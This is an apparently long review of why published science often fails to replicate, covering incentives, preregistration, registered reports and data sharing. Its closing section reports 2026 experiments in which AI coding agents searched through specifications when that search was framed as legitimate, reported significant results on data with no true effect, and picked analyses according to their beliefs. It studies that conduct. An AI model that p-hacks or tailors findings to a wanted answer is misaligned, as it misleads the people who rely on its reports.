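The high rate of statistically significant results is a cruder sign. As part of a large replication project, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, report that 90% of 3,066 claims from 200 papers were statistically significant. Even if every hypothesis that social scientists tested were true, studies with 80% power would get a significant result only 80% of the time.

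### How often findings replicate

Audits show that somebody filtered the results, but scientists have to repeat the studies to learn how many of the remaining findings are wrong. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, published replications of 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% had significant results, compared with only 36% of the replications, and the average effect in the replications was half as large.

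Tyner and colleagues were part of SCORE, a much larger effort funded by the US defence research agency DARPA. SCORE involved 865 researchers and nearly 3,900 papers from 2009 to 2018, according to Karolinska Institutet's *Half of social science results cannot be replicated* (2026). The replication team took positive claims from 54 well-known journals, used the original materials where possible, and had other scientists review each plan before the work began. They completed replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. For 49% of the papers, the new result was statistically significant and matched the original pattern. For another 10%, it was significant but showed an opposing pattern.

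The rate ranged across fields from 43% in economics to 63% in education, but chance could easily produce that gap with only 24 economics papers and 13 education papers. Replications with new data did about as well as those using existing data, and later papers did no better than earlier ones.

The other half of the findings probably include some real effects that the replications were too small to detect. The typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one, but the effects turned out to be much smaller, with the median correlation falling from 0.25 to 0.10. With 545 people, the median size of a replication, a simple test would detect a true correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time.

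The replication rate also depends on how success is defined. Tyner and colleagues tried 13 definitions and got rates from 29% to 75%. The highest rate came from pooling each replication with its original study, which favours success because the originals were chosen for being positive. The sample leans towards studies that somebody could afford to repeat, since the team completed replications for only 164 of the 1,500 eligible papers.

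The drop in effect size is harder to explain away than the pass rate. A correlation of 0.25 means one variable accounts for about 6% of the variation in another, and a correlation of 0.10 means 1%. Some shrinkage is inevitable when researchers retest only positive results, for the same reason that the winning method's score falls in the example of the 16 benchmark results. But the drop still implies that readers who take published effects in these fields at face value will usually overestimate the real effects.

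### Whether null results really pay less

None of this shows that incentives were responsible. For incentives to be responsible, journals and colleagues must reward positive results over equally good null ones, and scientists must behave differently because of it.

The first part is difficult to test with real papers, because studies with null results may also be smaller or clumsier. Chopra and colleagues avoided this problem by showing 480 economists from leading departments short descriptions of four invented studies each, and randomly varying the main result. In one study, researchers gave low-income students $8,000 towards college. Half the economists read that this raised graduation rates by 6.6 percentage points, and the other half read 1.1 points. The sample and the margin of error were identical in both versions.

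The economists thought a study was 14 percentage points less likely to be published if its result was null, a drop of about a quarter. They also rated the null version as less important and lower in quality. Journal editors answered much as PhD students did, so inexperience does not explain the penalty.

A preference for surprising results does not seem to explain the penalty for null results. When Chopra and colleagues told some economists what experts had predicted, null results did worse by a further 6 points if the experts had forecast a large effect, even though this made them more surprising. In a separate experiment, PhD students and early-career researchers judged null results to be much less precisely estimated, even though the stated precision was the same. Part of the penalty therefore seems to be a statistical mistake, which people with no career interest in the outcome could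 also make.

The economists were predicting how imaginary papers would fare at journals, and only 3.4% of those invited took part. If they were too pessimistic, the true penalty is smaller than they predicted. But pessimism can do harm even when it is mistaken, because researchers may give up before any editor has seen their work, as Franco's respondents did.

### Racing to be first

The best evidence that scientists change their behaviour in response to rewards comes from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Scientists deposit their models of these shapes in a shared database that records several measures of how well each model fits the experimental data, so quality is unusually easy to compare and hard to exaggerate. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, asked whether competition to publish first lowers the quality of these models.

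They first estimated how many citations each structure was likely to attract, using only facts that a scientist would know beforehand, such as the type of protein. Promising structures, those with high estimates, were more likely to have two teams working on them at once. Scientists finished structures at the 90th percentile of these estimates about two and a half months sooner than those at the 10th, and the quality of the structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower. The same scientist also did worse work on more promising structures, so sloppy scientists choosing popular topics do not fully explain the difference in quality.

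Structures of promising proteins might be lower in quality just because those proteins are harder to solve. Hill and Stein adjusted for the size of the molecule, which made little difference, and then compared the results with those of publicly funded consortia, which aim to cover as many kinds of protein as possible and publish papers on only a fifth of those they solve. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall just as steeply for the consortia, but it fell much less. If the difference between the two groups is the effect of competition, competition lowered quality by 0.4 standard deviations. The consortia may differ in other ways, such as money and equipment, but the gap between the groups was small for unpromising proteins and widest where competition was fiercest.

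They backed this up with a randomised experiment. They asked scientists to imagine a project with promising early results, and told some that a rival was almost certainly working on it and others that nobody else was. Among 309 structural biologists, those told of a rival planned to finish in 11 months instead of 17 and to do slightly fewer checks, such as repeating key experiments; an index of planned checks was 3.4% lower. Among more than 8,000 respondents from a wider range of sciences, the effect on speed appeared in every field and the effect on checking in most. These are answers about hypothetical projects, and the difference in checking is small.

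The reward that produces this behaviour is fairly modest. In an earlier paper on the same database, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that winning teams got more attention, but losing teams were only 2.6% less likely to publish. The harm is also partly temporary, because later teams usually produced better versions of the rushed structures. Hill and Stein estimate that this rework has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971.

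This is good evidence that rewarding speed reduces care, but it is not evidence about false positives, because a blurred protein structure is a poor measurement of something real. A research agent would face the same trade-off if its developer rewarded it for finishing quickly or gave it a fixed amount of computing time.

### Paying for papers and paying for patience

Some governments and universities have paid scientists directly for publishing in famous journals. *Changing Incentives to Publish* (Franzoni, Scellato and Stephan, 2011) compared countries' publication incentives with their submissions to the journal *Science* from 2000 to 2009. It distinguished cash bonuses, which were common in China, South Korea and Turkey, from promotion rules and from schemes such as Britain's, which tied a department's funding to its publications. Cash bonuses increased submissions but had no effect on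 how many papers the journal accepted, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Are Cash Bonuses the Right Incentive for Science Authors* (2011).

Scientists evidently respond to money, in this case by submitting more papers that the journal rejected. But countries that introduced bonuses were changing in other ways too, which may explain some of the increase. The result fits the simulations in which laboratories gained by producing more, though nobody checked whether the extra papers were less accurate.

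In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay and colleagues compared life scientists funded by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The Hughes institute commits to people for years at a time, tolerates early failure and lets them change direction, while NIH grants are shorter and tied to specific projects. The Hughes scientists went on to produce far more highly cited papers, but also more flops, as one would expect from people taking larger risks.

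The comparison is a limited guide to the effects of incentives. The institute picks scientists it expects to do well, and careful matching may not fully remove that advantage. Its funding is also generous, so some of the improvement may come from money rather than patience. Citations measure influence, not correctness. At most, the study suggests that judging research less often and over a longer period encourages bolder work. It doesn't show whether this also makes findings more reliable, and bold hypotheses are false more often.

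### When the funder wants a particular answer

Most academics want a positive result but do not much mind which one, while a drug company wants a result that favors its own drug. An agent that earns a point for one specific outcome is closer to the drug company.

Companies tend to fund trials of drugs they think are good and to choose weak competitors, so simply comparing industry-funded trials with others would mislead. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared trials of the same pair of drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against its rival Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12. It did better in one of three trials with other funding. All 17 trials assigned patients to a drug at random, and neither patients nor doctors knew which drug each patient was taking.

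Oostrom found that, across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug looked 49% more effective relative to the other treatments in a trial when its manufacturer sponsored the trial. The estimate was 83% when Oostrom used only differences among industry-funded trials, where companies often had opposing interests. The result came mainly from the antidepressant trials, and there were too few antipsychotic trials to draw a conclusion about those drugs.

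Selective publication seems to matter much more than trial design in explaining the sponsors' favourable results. Sponsors were more likely to publish when their drug did well, and this pattern was weaker for drugs without a sponsor in the trial. Sponsors may also have designed trials to favour their drugs, through doses, trial length or choice of patients. However, the measurable features of the design accounted for only about 4% of the effect, although the uncertainty is wide enough to allow for nearly half.

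To estimate how much this contributed, Oostrom looked at 163 antidepressant trials registered between 2006 and 2010 and found results for only 23% of them, which suggests that about four trials were conducted for every one with known results. If the missing trials resembled the unpublished ones that researchers later obtained, including them would remove about half or about 90% of the sponsorship effect, depending on how many are assumed to be missing. Oostrom acknowledges that these calculations are rough, because nobody knows what the missing trials found.

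A strong financial interest in one answer therefore changed the literature substantially, apparently without much tampering inside the trials. Rules on dosage, randomisation and outcome measures leave a company little room for p-hacking, so the easiest option was to suppress trials with unfavourable results. If an agent's reward similarly depends on a particular answer, a developer who blocks one route to a positive result should expect the agent to find whichever route remains.

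### Explanations other than incentives

Critics of the incentive explanation point out that findings can fail to replicate for reasons unrelated to careers. Tyner and colleagues list small samples, unreliable measurements and low rigour alongside a culture that rewards novelty. They add that a replication can fail by chance, or because it differs from the original in some way nobody realised mattered.

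Even without p-hacking, small samples can substantially exaggerate the effects that reach significance. Suppose that the true correlation is 0.10, the median in the SCORE replications, and that many honest teams each test 206 people, the median in the original studies. With that sample, a correlation has to reach about 0.14 to be significant, so the roughly 30% of teams that get a significant result will be those whose data happened to exaggerate the effect. Their correlations will average about 0.18. The median in the original studies was 0.25, so in this rough calculation, small samples and selection for significance produce about half of the exaggeration. P-hacking, or effects that do not exist, would have to account for the rest.

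But low power exaggerates effects only when something selects for positive results. If journals published all the teams' results, the results would be noisy, but their average would be 0.10. Low power is therefore only partly an alternative to the incentive explanation. Incentives may also be one reason scientists run small studies, as Smaldino and McElreath argue.

Poor training is an alternative explanation that depends less on incentives. When Simmons and colleagues talked to other researchers, they found that many believed repeatedly checking for significance hardly affects the false-positive rate. In their simulations, someone who starts with ten people per group and tests again after each additional person per group, up to 50, gets a false positive 22% of the time. A scientist who does not know this will check repeatedly because it is convenient. If ignorance were the main problem,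 teaching people about p-hacking should largely stop it, whereas if rewards were, people would continue as long as they could get away with it, or switch to practices that nobody had yet condemned. The survey answers are consistent with ignorance in the case of practices that psychologists considered defensible, but temptation is a better fit for falsifying data, which hardly anybody defended.

Others blame weak theory. If a field's theories do not predict which effects to expect, its researchers will test many false hypotheses and, by the formula in the previous section, publish many false positives even if everyone is honest. This could explain much of psychology's trouble with replication, but it is less convincing as a general explanation because fields with very different kinds of theory had similar replication rates in SCORE.

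The most direct challenge comes from Daniele Fanelli, who has looked for the effects of publication pressure and mostly failed to find them. In 2015 Fanelli and two colleagues compared scientists whose papers had been retracted with scientists who had published similar papers that had not. Prolific scientists and those in highly competitive countries had fewer retractions, although they should have had more if pressure caused misconduct. In 2017 Fanelli, Costas and Ioannidis examined a large sample of meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies on one question, and found that prolific scientists did not generally report more exaggerated effects. Early-career researchers did, as did people in small or long-distance collaborations, where colleagues may check each other's work less.

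Fanelli's results are mixed. In the 2015 comparison, countries that paid scientists cash for publications also had more retractions. In 2010 Fanelli reported that papers from American states where academics published more were more likely to support their hypotheses. Retractions are a poor measure of p-hacking, since journals rarely retract a paper for it, and some scientists may publish a lot because of skill or a large staff rather than pressure. Still, anyone who claims that pressure to publish is the main cause of bad research has to explain why the scientists who publish most do not look worse.

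One possible answer is that the comparison tests the wrong mechanism. It would detect people who cut corners because they personally feel pressure, but it could miss selection, because after a few generations nearly everyone would have learned the careless methods, whether or not they were under pressure themselves. However, Hill and Stein's experiment, Franco's respondents and the sponsored drug trials all concern people or companies that knew what would be rewarded. To test selection, someone would have to follow methods from supervisors to students over decades and check whether the careless laboratories produced more successors.

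## How well preregistration, registered reports and replication worked for humans

If rewards for positive results helped make the literature unreliable, scientists should be able to improve it by changing when they get the reward or by making bad practice easier to detect, and they have tried both. Preregistration shows readers what a researcher originally planned. A *registered report* moves the reward earlier, because a journal reviews the paper and accepts it in principle before the results exist. Data sharing and replication don't change the reward, but they make it more likely that somebody will catch a bad result.

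### Writing the plan down first

To preregister a study, a researcher uploads the plan to a registry that blocks later changes, then collects the data and links to the plan in the published paper. The researcher can still run other analyses, but anyone who compares the plan with the paper can see which ones came later. If the psychologist in the gum experiment had preregistered, she would have had to report her p-value of 0.40 or publish a paper that visibly left out a planned analysis.

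Medicine was the first field to preregister studies on a large scale. A 1997 US law led to the registry ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000, and by 2005 a committee of leading medical editors required registration for publication (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022, *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports*).

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 published from 2000 onwards. Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publishing them, and none of the earlier ones. Twelve of the later trials found a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure,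 so about half could have claimed success if their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results.

Other things changed around 2000, and Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the drop. They found little support for some rival explanations. For example, later trials were no less likely to compare the treatment with a placebo. But ordinary heart care had improved, so new treatments had less to add, and the institute had become much more involved in running the trials.

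The earlier trials also used different measures of success. By a rough count from the paper's list, 16 of the 30 earlier trials used something like blood pressure or the width of an artery, which a drug can often change without saving lives, compared with four of the 25 later trials. Among trials that counted deaths, heart attacks and similar events, seven of 14 succeeded before 2000 and one of 21 afterwards, so the change in measures doesn't explain the drop. The dates are a bigger problem for the registration explanation. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so their investigators probably registered them partway through. Late registration can still stop investigators from switching the main outcome at the end, but it is a weaker safeguard than a plan made before the trial starts.

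Other evidence from medicine is mixed. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, cite an unpublished study by Fang and Humphreys, which found no change in p-values near the significance threshold after medical journals began to require registration. They also cite Oostrom, who found that registration requirements reduced the advantage drugs have in trials sponsored by their manufacturers. Both findings could be right, because drug companies seem to have gained this advantage mainly by leaving trials unpublished, which is easier to notice when there is a public list of trials.

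### Registration without a plan

The American Economic Association's registry requires only basic information about a trial and makes a detailed analysis plan optional, so the effect of registering can be separated from the effect of planning. Brodeur and colleagues collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 papers on randomised trials in 15 leading economics journals. Researchers had preregistered 83 of the trials, 44 of them with a plan. As in Brodeur's earlier work, the team compared how many results fell just above and just below the 5% significance threshold.

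Registering a trial made no detectable difference on its own. A significant result was about 1.65 times as likely to be published as a null one, whether or not the trial was registered. Registering a trial with a plan did seem to matter. Among registered trials, results close to the significance threshold were about 10 percentage points less likely to be significant if the trial had a plan. Significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as null ones in registered trials with a plan, and 2.09 times as likely in those without one.

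Brodeur and colleagues call this part of their analysis exploratory because they had not preregistered it. The difference did not appear at the 10% threshold. More importantly, trials with a plan had no fewer narrowly significant results than unregistered trials, so the difference may partly reflect something unusual about researchers who register without a plan. Some of them may have wanted the credibility of registration without its constraints. The team also warns that the benefit might disappear if journals made plans compulsory, because researchers who now volunteer a plan may be more careful anyway.

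The registrations still left researchers a lot of freedom in what they reported. Some named an outcome as specific as the incidence of cardiac arrest, while others listed only "health outcomes". About a third of the estimates in preregistered papers used outcomes that the registration did not mention, and eight papers reported none of their registered outcomes among their main results. The study counted a trial as preregistered if researchers had registered it before it ended, and only 29 of the 83 were registered before they began.

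In psychology, preregistration normally includes an analysis plan, but researchers do not always follow it. Pick, Takola and colleagues reviewed evidence from several disciplines in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, written for a society that promotes open research. They cite audits by three teams that found researchers had departed from their plans without telling readers. Franco and colleagues had found something similar in the survey experiments they traced, where about 40% of the studies did not report all their experimental conditions and about 70% did not report all the outcomes in the original questionnaire.

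This may be why the effect on published results is hard to find. Van den Akker and colleagues compared preregistered psychology papers, separately from registered reports, with ordinary papers and found no difference in the share of positive results. The preregistered studies did have larger samples. An earlier comparison by Schäfer and Schwarz was more favourable to preregistration, with a median effect size of 0.16 in preregistered work and 0.36 in ordinary papers. Its preregistered sample included registered reports, but papers with only a preregistration had similarly small effects.

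Some departures from a plan are sensible, such as when participants drop out, a measure turns out not to work, or somebody invents a better statistical method. Readers can allow for such changes if the paper mentions them, but economists have no firm custom of reporting them. A dishonest researcher can also finish the analysis first and register the "plan" afterwards. Pick and colleagues argue that preregistration still makes cheating harder, because it then requires deliberate deception and not just a convenient choice of cut-off.

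Preregistration also takes time, especially for researchers without assistants. In a survey that Pick and colleagues cite, researchers said it improved their hypotheses and designs but made projects somewhat longer and more stressful. Preregistration doesn't change journals' preference for positive results, so a researcher who gets a null result has as much reason as before to look for a positive one.

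### Accepting papers before the results exist

Registered reports remove much of that motive. The process described by Chambers and Tzavella has four steps:

1. The authors send a journal their research question, hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, usually before collecting data.
2. Reviewers criticise the proposal and the authors revise it. If the editor approves, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results, provided that the authors follow the plan and interpret the evidence fairly.
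3. The authors register the approved plan and carry out the study.
4. They submit the full paper, including any unplanned analyses, which they must label. Reviewers check that the authors followed the plan and that the conclusions fit the evidence. They cannot recommend rejection because they dislike the result or have thought of a new objection to the method.

In 1966 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal proposed judging research on its procedures alone. The *European Journal of Parapsychology* was the first journal to try something like the modern registered report, from 1976 to 1992. Mainstream psychology journals took up registered reports in 2013. By 2022 about 300 journals offered them, mostly as an option alongside ordinary papers.

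*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis 96% of the time and the registered reports 44%. The lower figure is much easier to believe. Some journals require registered reports to have 90% power, and at that level honest researchers would get positive results 44% of the time if slightly under half of their hypotheses were true.

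Part of the gap may come from who uses registered reports and what they use them for. Chambers and Tzavella point out that authors who are guaranteed publication may test riskier ideas, and that careful researchers may be more likely to choose registered reports. About half of the hypotheses in registered reports come from replications, and scientists may prefer to replicate findings they already doubt. But replications alone could not explain a gap this large. If half of the papers were replications and only a third of those succeeded, the original studies would still have succeeded about 55% of the time, far below 96%.

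Soderberg, Errington and colleagues (2021) asked 353 researchers to review papers from a set of 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers. They matched the ordinary papers by author and journal, according to the Center for Open Science's *initial evidence that registered reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021). Registered reports averaged higher ratings on all 19 criteria, with large advantages in rigour and overall quality. The two groups did not clearly differ in novelty or creativity, which is some reassurance that the format does not produce only safe, dull work. Reviewers who were sceptical of registered reports gave similar ratings.

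The matching reduces the worry that careful authors are more likely to choose registered reports, though the same author might still save the best ideas for one. Reviewers could sometimes tell which format they were reading. Many of the people evaluating registered reports also promote them. Chambers edits them at several journals, and some of Soderberg's team worked for the Center for Open Science, a non-profit that campaigns for open research practices.

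The case for registered reports so far rests on observational comparisons, though Pick and colleagues judge them much more consistent than the evidence for preregistration. A randomised trial would give stronger evidence, and Nosek and colleagues (2022) set out plans for one in *NSF Science of Science Proposal*. The Center for Open Science has since been recruiting journals for *The Registered Revisions Project*, a set of randomised trials of a related policy that applies early acceptance to new work done during peer review.

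Registered reports also have loopholes. In 2018 only half of the 70 journals that had permanently adopted the format required authors to make the approved plan public, so readers often had to trust that the reviewers had checked it. A few years later, Chambers and Tzavella reported that 87% of a larger group of journals required this. Some plans are so loosely worded that readers cannot tell exactly what the hypothesis was.

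Acceptance in principle also gives researchers less reason to collect the data carefully. At three journals where Chambers handles registered reports, editors had rejected none at the final stage. Journals can guard against careless work by agreeing on quality checks in advance, such as a test that should detect a known effect. If that test fails, a null result on the main question means little.

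The main practical drawback of registered reports is that the first review usually delays data collection by several months, which is hard on researchers with short contracts or grants they must spend quickly. A journal and an ethics committee may also both demand changes to the same plan, sending researchers back and forth between them. The format suits exploratory work badly, because a researcher who does not yet know what to look for cannot write a detailed plan.

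### Sharing data and repeating studies

Sharing data and code lets other people check a paper. In the count described in the first section, most authors who promised to share theirs on request did not. Some journals therefore require authors to deposit the files before publication, and a few run the code themselves.

SCORE, the project behind the replications described in the previous section, also tested how often this kind of checking is possible. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioral sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) looked for the data behind 600 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They obtained data for 24% of the papers, and both data and code for 20%. Availability ranged from 54% in political science to 3% in education.

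The analysts then tried to reproduce the results. They matched the published numbers exactly for 54% of the papers they could test and at least approximately for 74%, according to WesternU's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?*, which summarises the final figures. An approximate match had effects within 15% of the originals and p-values within 0.05. When the authors had shared both data and code, the rates were 77% and 91%. When the analysts had to rebuild the dataset from an original source such as a census, they got an exact match only 11% of the time.

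If the 77% rate applies to every paper with shared data and code, a reader could obtain both and get exactly the published numbers for roughly one in six of the 600 papers. Sharing may not be the only reason for the higher success rate, because researchers who keep tidy files are probably more willing to share them. A failed reproduction also doesn't prove that the finding is false, since the analyst may have misunderstood a vague description of the method.

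Journal rules seem to affect sharing. Political science and economics journals more often require data and code. Data from papers in those fields were easier to obtain, and the results were easier to reproduce. The proportion of sampled journals requiring data sharing rose from 27% in 2018 to 52% in 2025, too late to affect the papers that Miske and colleagues tested.

Data-sharing rules do little against p-hacking, because rerunning a p-hacked analysis on the same data usually gives the same result. A researcher can also comply with the rules by depositing a cleaned dataset that leaves out participants whose data weakened the result. Sharing helps only if the files are complete and somebody tries other specifications.

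Replication would expose the gum effect, but it takes far more work and needs funding. DARPA funded SCORE, but most papers will never attract that kind of money. Publishing a replication can be difficult too. Some reformers have proposed that journals publish any sound replication of their own papers, however embarrassing. When Chambers and Tzavella reviewed the idea, only *Royal Society Open Science* had fully adopted it.

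The threat of replication is therefore a weak deterrent. Suppose that scientists replicate one paper in a hundred and that replication always exposes a false finding. Publishing a false finding would still benefit an author on average unless the penalty for exposure was more than a hundred times the benefit of the paper. Real penalties are far smaller. Several famous replication failures occurred during the years SCORE covered, but later papers held up no better than earlier ones. An author whose finding fails to replicate can also blame differences between the two studies, sometimes rightly.

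### The reformers' own paper

In November 2023 John Protzko and colleagues published a paper, since retracted, that appeared to show the reforms worked. Four laboratories had spent six years testing new ideas in social science, using large samples, preregistration and open materials, and then repeating one another's experiments. Across 16 discoveries, the effects in the replications were on average 97% as large as those in the original laboratory's confirmatory tests. The paper reported a replication rate of 86%, according to a news report shared under the title *Scientific rigor proponents retract paper on benefits of scientific rigor*. The Center for Open Science welcomed the result in *the reforms are working*.

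The authors included Brian Nosek, the centre's executive director, and Leif Nelson, one of the three authors of *False-Positive Psychology*.

The blog post *of course its preregistered just give me a sec* (2023) quotes the paper as stating that "All confirmatory tests, replications and analyses were preregistered". Bak-Coleman and Devezer, in *Claims about scientific rigour require rigour*, checked this claim against the project's records. They found that the study was originally meant to test whether effects shrink merely because scientists investigate them, an idea that would overturn basic assumptions about how the world works. The data did not support it. The project team moved most of those null results to the supplement and wrote about replicability instead, using measures and analyses that they had not preregistered.

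The journal retracted the paper in September 2024, citing practices that preregistration is supposed to prevent: misstated hypotheses, false claims of preregistration, outcomes and analyses selected "with knowledge of the data", and incomplete reporting.

The researchers contested some of the criticism, and the editors left open the possibility of a new submission. Some of the trouble may have come from confusion, since the project had 17 authors and six years of files. But ignorance about p-hacking, one of the rival explanations in the previous section, is unlikely here, because few people knew more about it than these researchers. They did have an attractive story and a null result that did not fit it.

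The registered plan helped expose the problem, but preregistration did not prevent it. In *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…*, Jessica Hullman (2024) describes serving as a reviewer in the journal's investigation. Two of the paper's earlier reviewers had already complained that it included too little about its pilot studies. Hullman looked for the preregistrations claimed for those pilots and found only a handful. The investigation took more than seven months, and most papers never get that much scrutiny.

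The 16 findings may still be true, and the reforms may still be useful, despite the retraction. But even with perfect reporting, the study could not have shown that the reforms caused the high replication rate, because it had no comparison group of laboratories working in the usual way.

### The remedies compared

The third column concerns evidence that a remedy makes published results more reliable, except where it says otherwise.

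| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Strength of the evidence | Known way round it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration without a detailed plan | Hidden studies and switched outcomes | Weak and mixed: positive heart trials fell sharply, but much else changed; no detectable benefit in economics | Register late or describe outcomes vaguely |
| Preregistration with an analysis plan | P-hacking and selective reporting | Mixed: some benefit in economics, conflicting results in psychology | Depart from the plan without saying so, or write it after seeing the results |
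| Registered reports | Publication bias, p-hacking and selective reporting | Moderate: large differences from ordinary papers, but only in observational studies | Keep the plan loose or private, or collect data carelessly once the journal has accepted the paper |
| Compulsory sharing of data and code | Errors in analysis and reporting | Moderate for reproduction; little direct evidence on p-hacking | Deposit only cleaned data, or files that nobody else can use |
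| Replication | False positives from any cause | Strong for detecting unreliable findings, weak for deterring them | Rely on the small chance that anyone will repeat the study, or dispute the match if somebody does |

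## Experiments that push AI analysts towards a wanted result

A scientist who analysed the same data twice, once with an incentive to find a positive result and once without, would remember the first attempt. An AI agent can start afresh each time, so in 2026 several teams ran experiments that kept the data and the question the same and changed only the instructions. Most of these experiments tested *coding agents*, in which a language model writes analysis code, runs it, reads the output and decides what to do next.

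### Asking for a significant result

In February 2026, Samuel Asher and colleagues gave two coding agents, one running on Claude Opus 4.6 and the other on GPT-5.2-Codex, the data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect. Over 640 sessions, the team combined two ways of framing the research with four levels of pressure to find a significant result. According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary instructions and refused direct requests for significance as scientific misconduct. When the request presented a search through specifications as a legitimate part of the work, both complied and searched systematically. The estimates grew most in the studies whose designs left the most choices open.

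The refusals therefore depended on how the request described the practice. The psychologists in the 2012 survey similarly distinguished questionable practices from falsifying data. A tendency to refuse p-hacking offers little protection if the user sincerely describes the search as good practice.

When the question is open, agents may report false findings even without such wording. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88% of the time, and the highest rate among the four was 98%. An analyst using the usual 5% threshold would have to run 15 independent tests and report the best one to reach 54%, and 41 to reach 88%.

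This is consistent with Asher's finding of stability. Asher's agents had a published question to answer, while these agents could choose what to test, and the request for something compelling encouraged them to choose based on the results. The experiment doesn't show that the same agents would do this with a question fixed in advance.

Gunsilius and colleagues also measured how much an agent's choice of analysis depends on the result. They ran the code from an agent's finished analysis on many random subsamples of the data and grouped the subsamples by whether the p-value was larger than the original one. They then started the agent afresh on subsamples from both groups and counted how often it chose the same analysis again. If the agent ignored the results when choosing, the rate would be about the same in both groups.

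Gunsilius and colleagues gave AI agents data from a well-known study of the minimum wage and asked for the most statistically compelling result. GPT-6.1-Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when the result looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept choosing the same specification. On a dataset about immigration and welfare, GPT-6-Luna explicitly tried to restrain its search, but it still chose its analysis 2.42 times as often when the result was significant. Some agents adjusted their p-values for the number of tests they had run. The researchers found that this did not make the results valid, because the set of tests they adjusted for also depended on what the agents had seen in the data.

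An experiment by Balani and Panda suggests that whether AI analysts produce a wanted result depends heavily on whether they can try different analyses. They gave a language model a finished summary of a study's results, so it had no data to reanalyse. They combined four kinds of result with four instructions, one of which asked for the strongest possible positive interpretation, and collected 480 reports. A second model compared each report with the correct interpretation and judged that only five overstated the results.

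When the study was large enough to show convincingly that there was no effect, asking for a positive interpretation changed the tone of 90% of reports but did not change any conclusions. When the study was too small to settle the question, all 30 reports reached a wrong conclusion, but most were too confident that there was no effect, the opposite of what the instruction encouraged. Telling the model to be brutally critical did more obvious damage, because it then cast unwarranted doubt on a real effect in 97% of reports. A developer who adds a harsh AI reviewer to prevent false positives may therefore also lose true findings.

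### Giving the analyst a belief

A user can also influence an agent without asking for a result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) assigned agents opposing beliefs about four disputed questions: how immigration affects support for the welfare state, how coffee affects health, whether social media affects teenagers' mental health, and whether the balance of two groups of gut bacteria affects body weight. A short paragraph gave each agent its belief, paraphrased from a real position in the literature. Every agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and received the same instruction to analyse the data rigorously, with no request to p-hack or reach a particular conclusion.

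Each agent worked for ten rounds, fitting ten statistical models in each, and could look at all its earlier results before choosing the next ten. At the end it picked one of the 100 models as its final report. The experiment used 20 agents for each belief on each question, which produced 160 reports. A report took about 15 minutes and cost about $1.68.

The immigration question came from a *many-analyst study*, in which independent teams test the same hypothesis on the same data. The teams estimated the change in support for welfare when the immigrant share of the population rises by one percentage point. Researchers later compared the results of 42 human teams with those teams' views on immigration. On average, the estimates of pro-immigration teams were 2.8 percentage points higher than those of anti-immigration teams. The gap between the two groups of AI agents was 2.0 points, or 72% of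 the human gap.

The agents differed far more than the human teams in statistical significance. A z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values above about 2 or below about -2 count as significant. The average z-statistics of the two groups of agents were 5.7 apart, compared with 0.6 for the human teams. Although the agents disagreed slightly less than people about the size of the effect, they seemed to have much stronger evidence for their opposing answers.

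Miao and colleagues then shuffled the data so that immigration had no real connection with attitudes to welfare. The agents still disagreed, by 0.8 points. That disagreement must have come from how they chose their analyses, since there was no effect to find. The gap was larger on the real data, probably because real data contain more patterns that an analyst can count as evidence or adjust away, such as lasting differences between countries.

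An agent's belief can influence which models it tries (*exploration*) and which of those it reports (*selection*). Studies of human teams usually record only the final report, so they cannot separate the two effects. Miao and colleagues had a log of every model, and they averaged the estimates in each round for each belief. In round one, agents with opposing beliefs got almost identical results. The gap widened over the following rounds as the agents used earlier results to decide what to try. The gap at round ten measured the effect of exploration. The gap between the final reports was larger, and the increase measured the effect of selection. Both effects were substantial on all four questions.

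The logs also show agents exploring in different directions. When simple models suggested that immigration reduces support for welfare, one anti-immigration agent recorded this as a consistent pattern. A pro-immigration agent with nearly the same numbers attributed them to other differences between countries and planned to adjust for those. Either response could be reasonable, as could the cut-offs that Simmons and colleagues found in psychology articles.

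The choice of measure mattered most. Estimates tended to be negative when models counted immigrants already living in a country and positive when they counted recent arrivals. Pro-immigration agents had about twice the odds of using recent arrivals, and human teams on the two sides had differed in the same direction. The agents need not think like people to produce this pattern, because anyone who tries both measures, sees the results and prefers a positive one will move towards recent arrivals.

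### What reviewers catch

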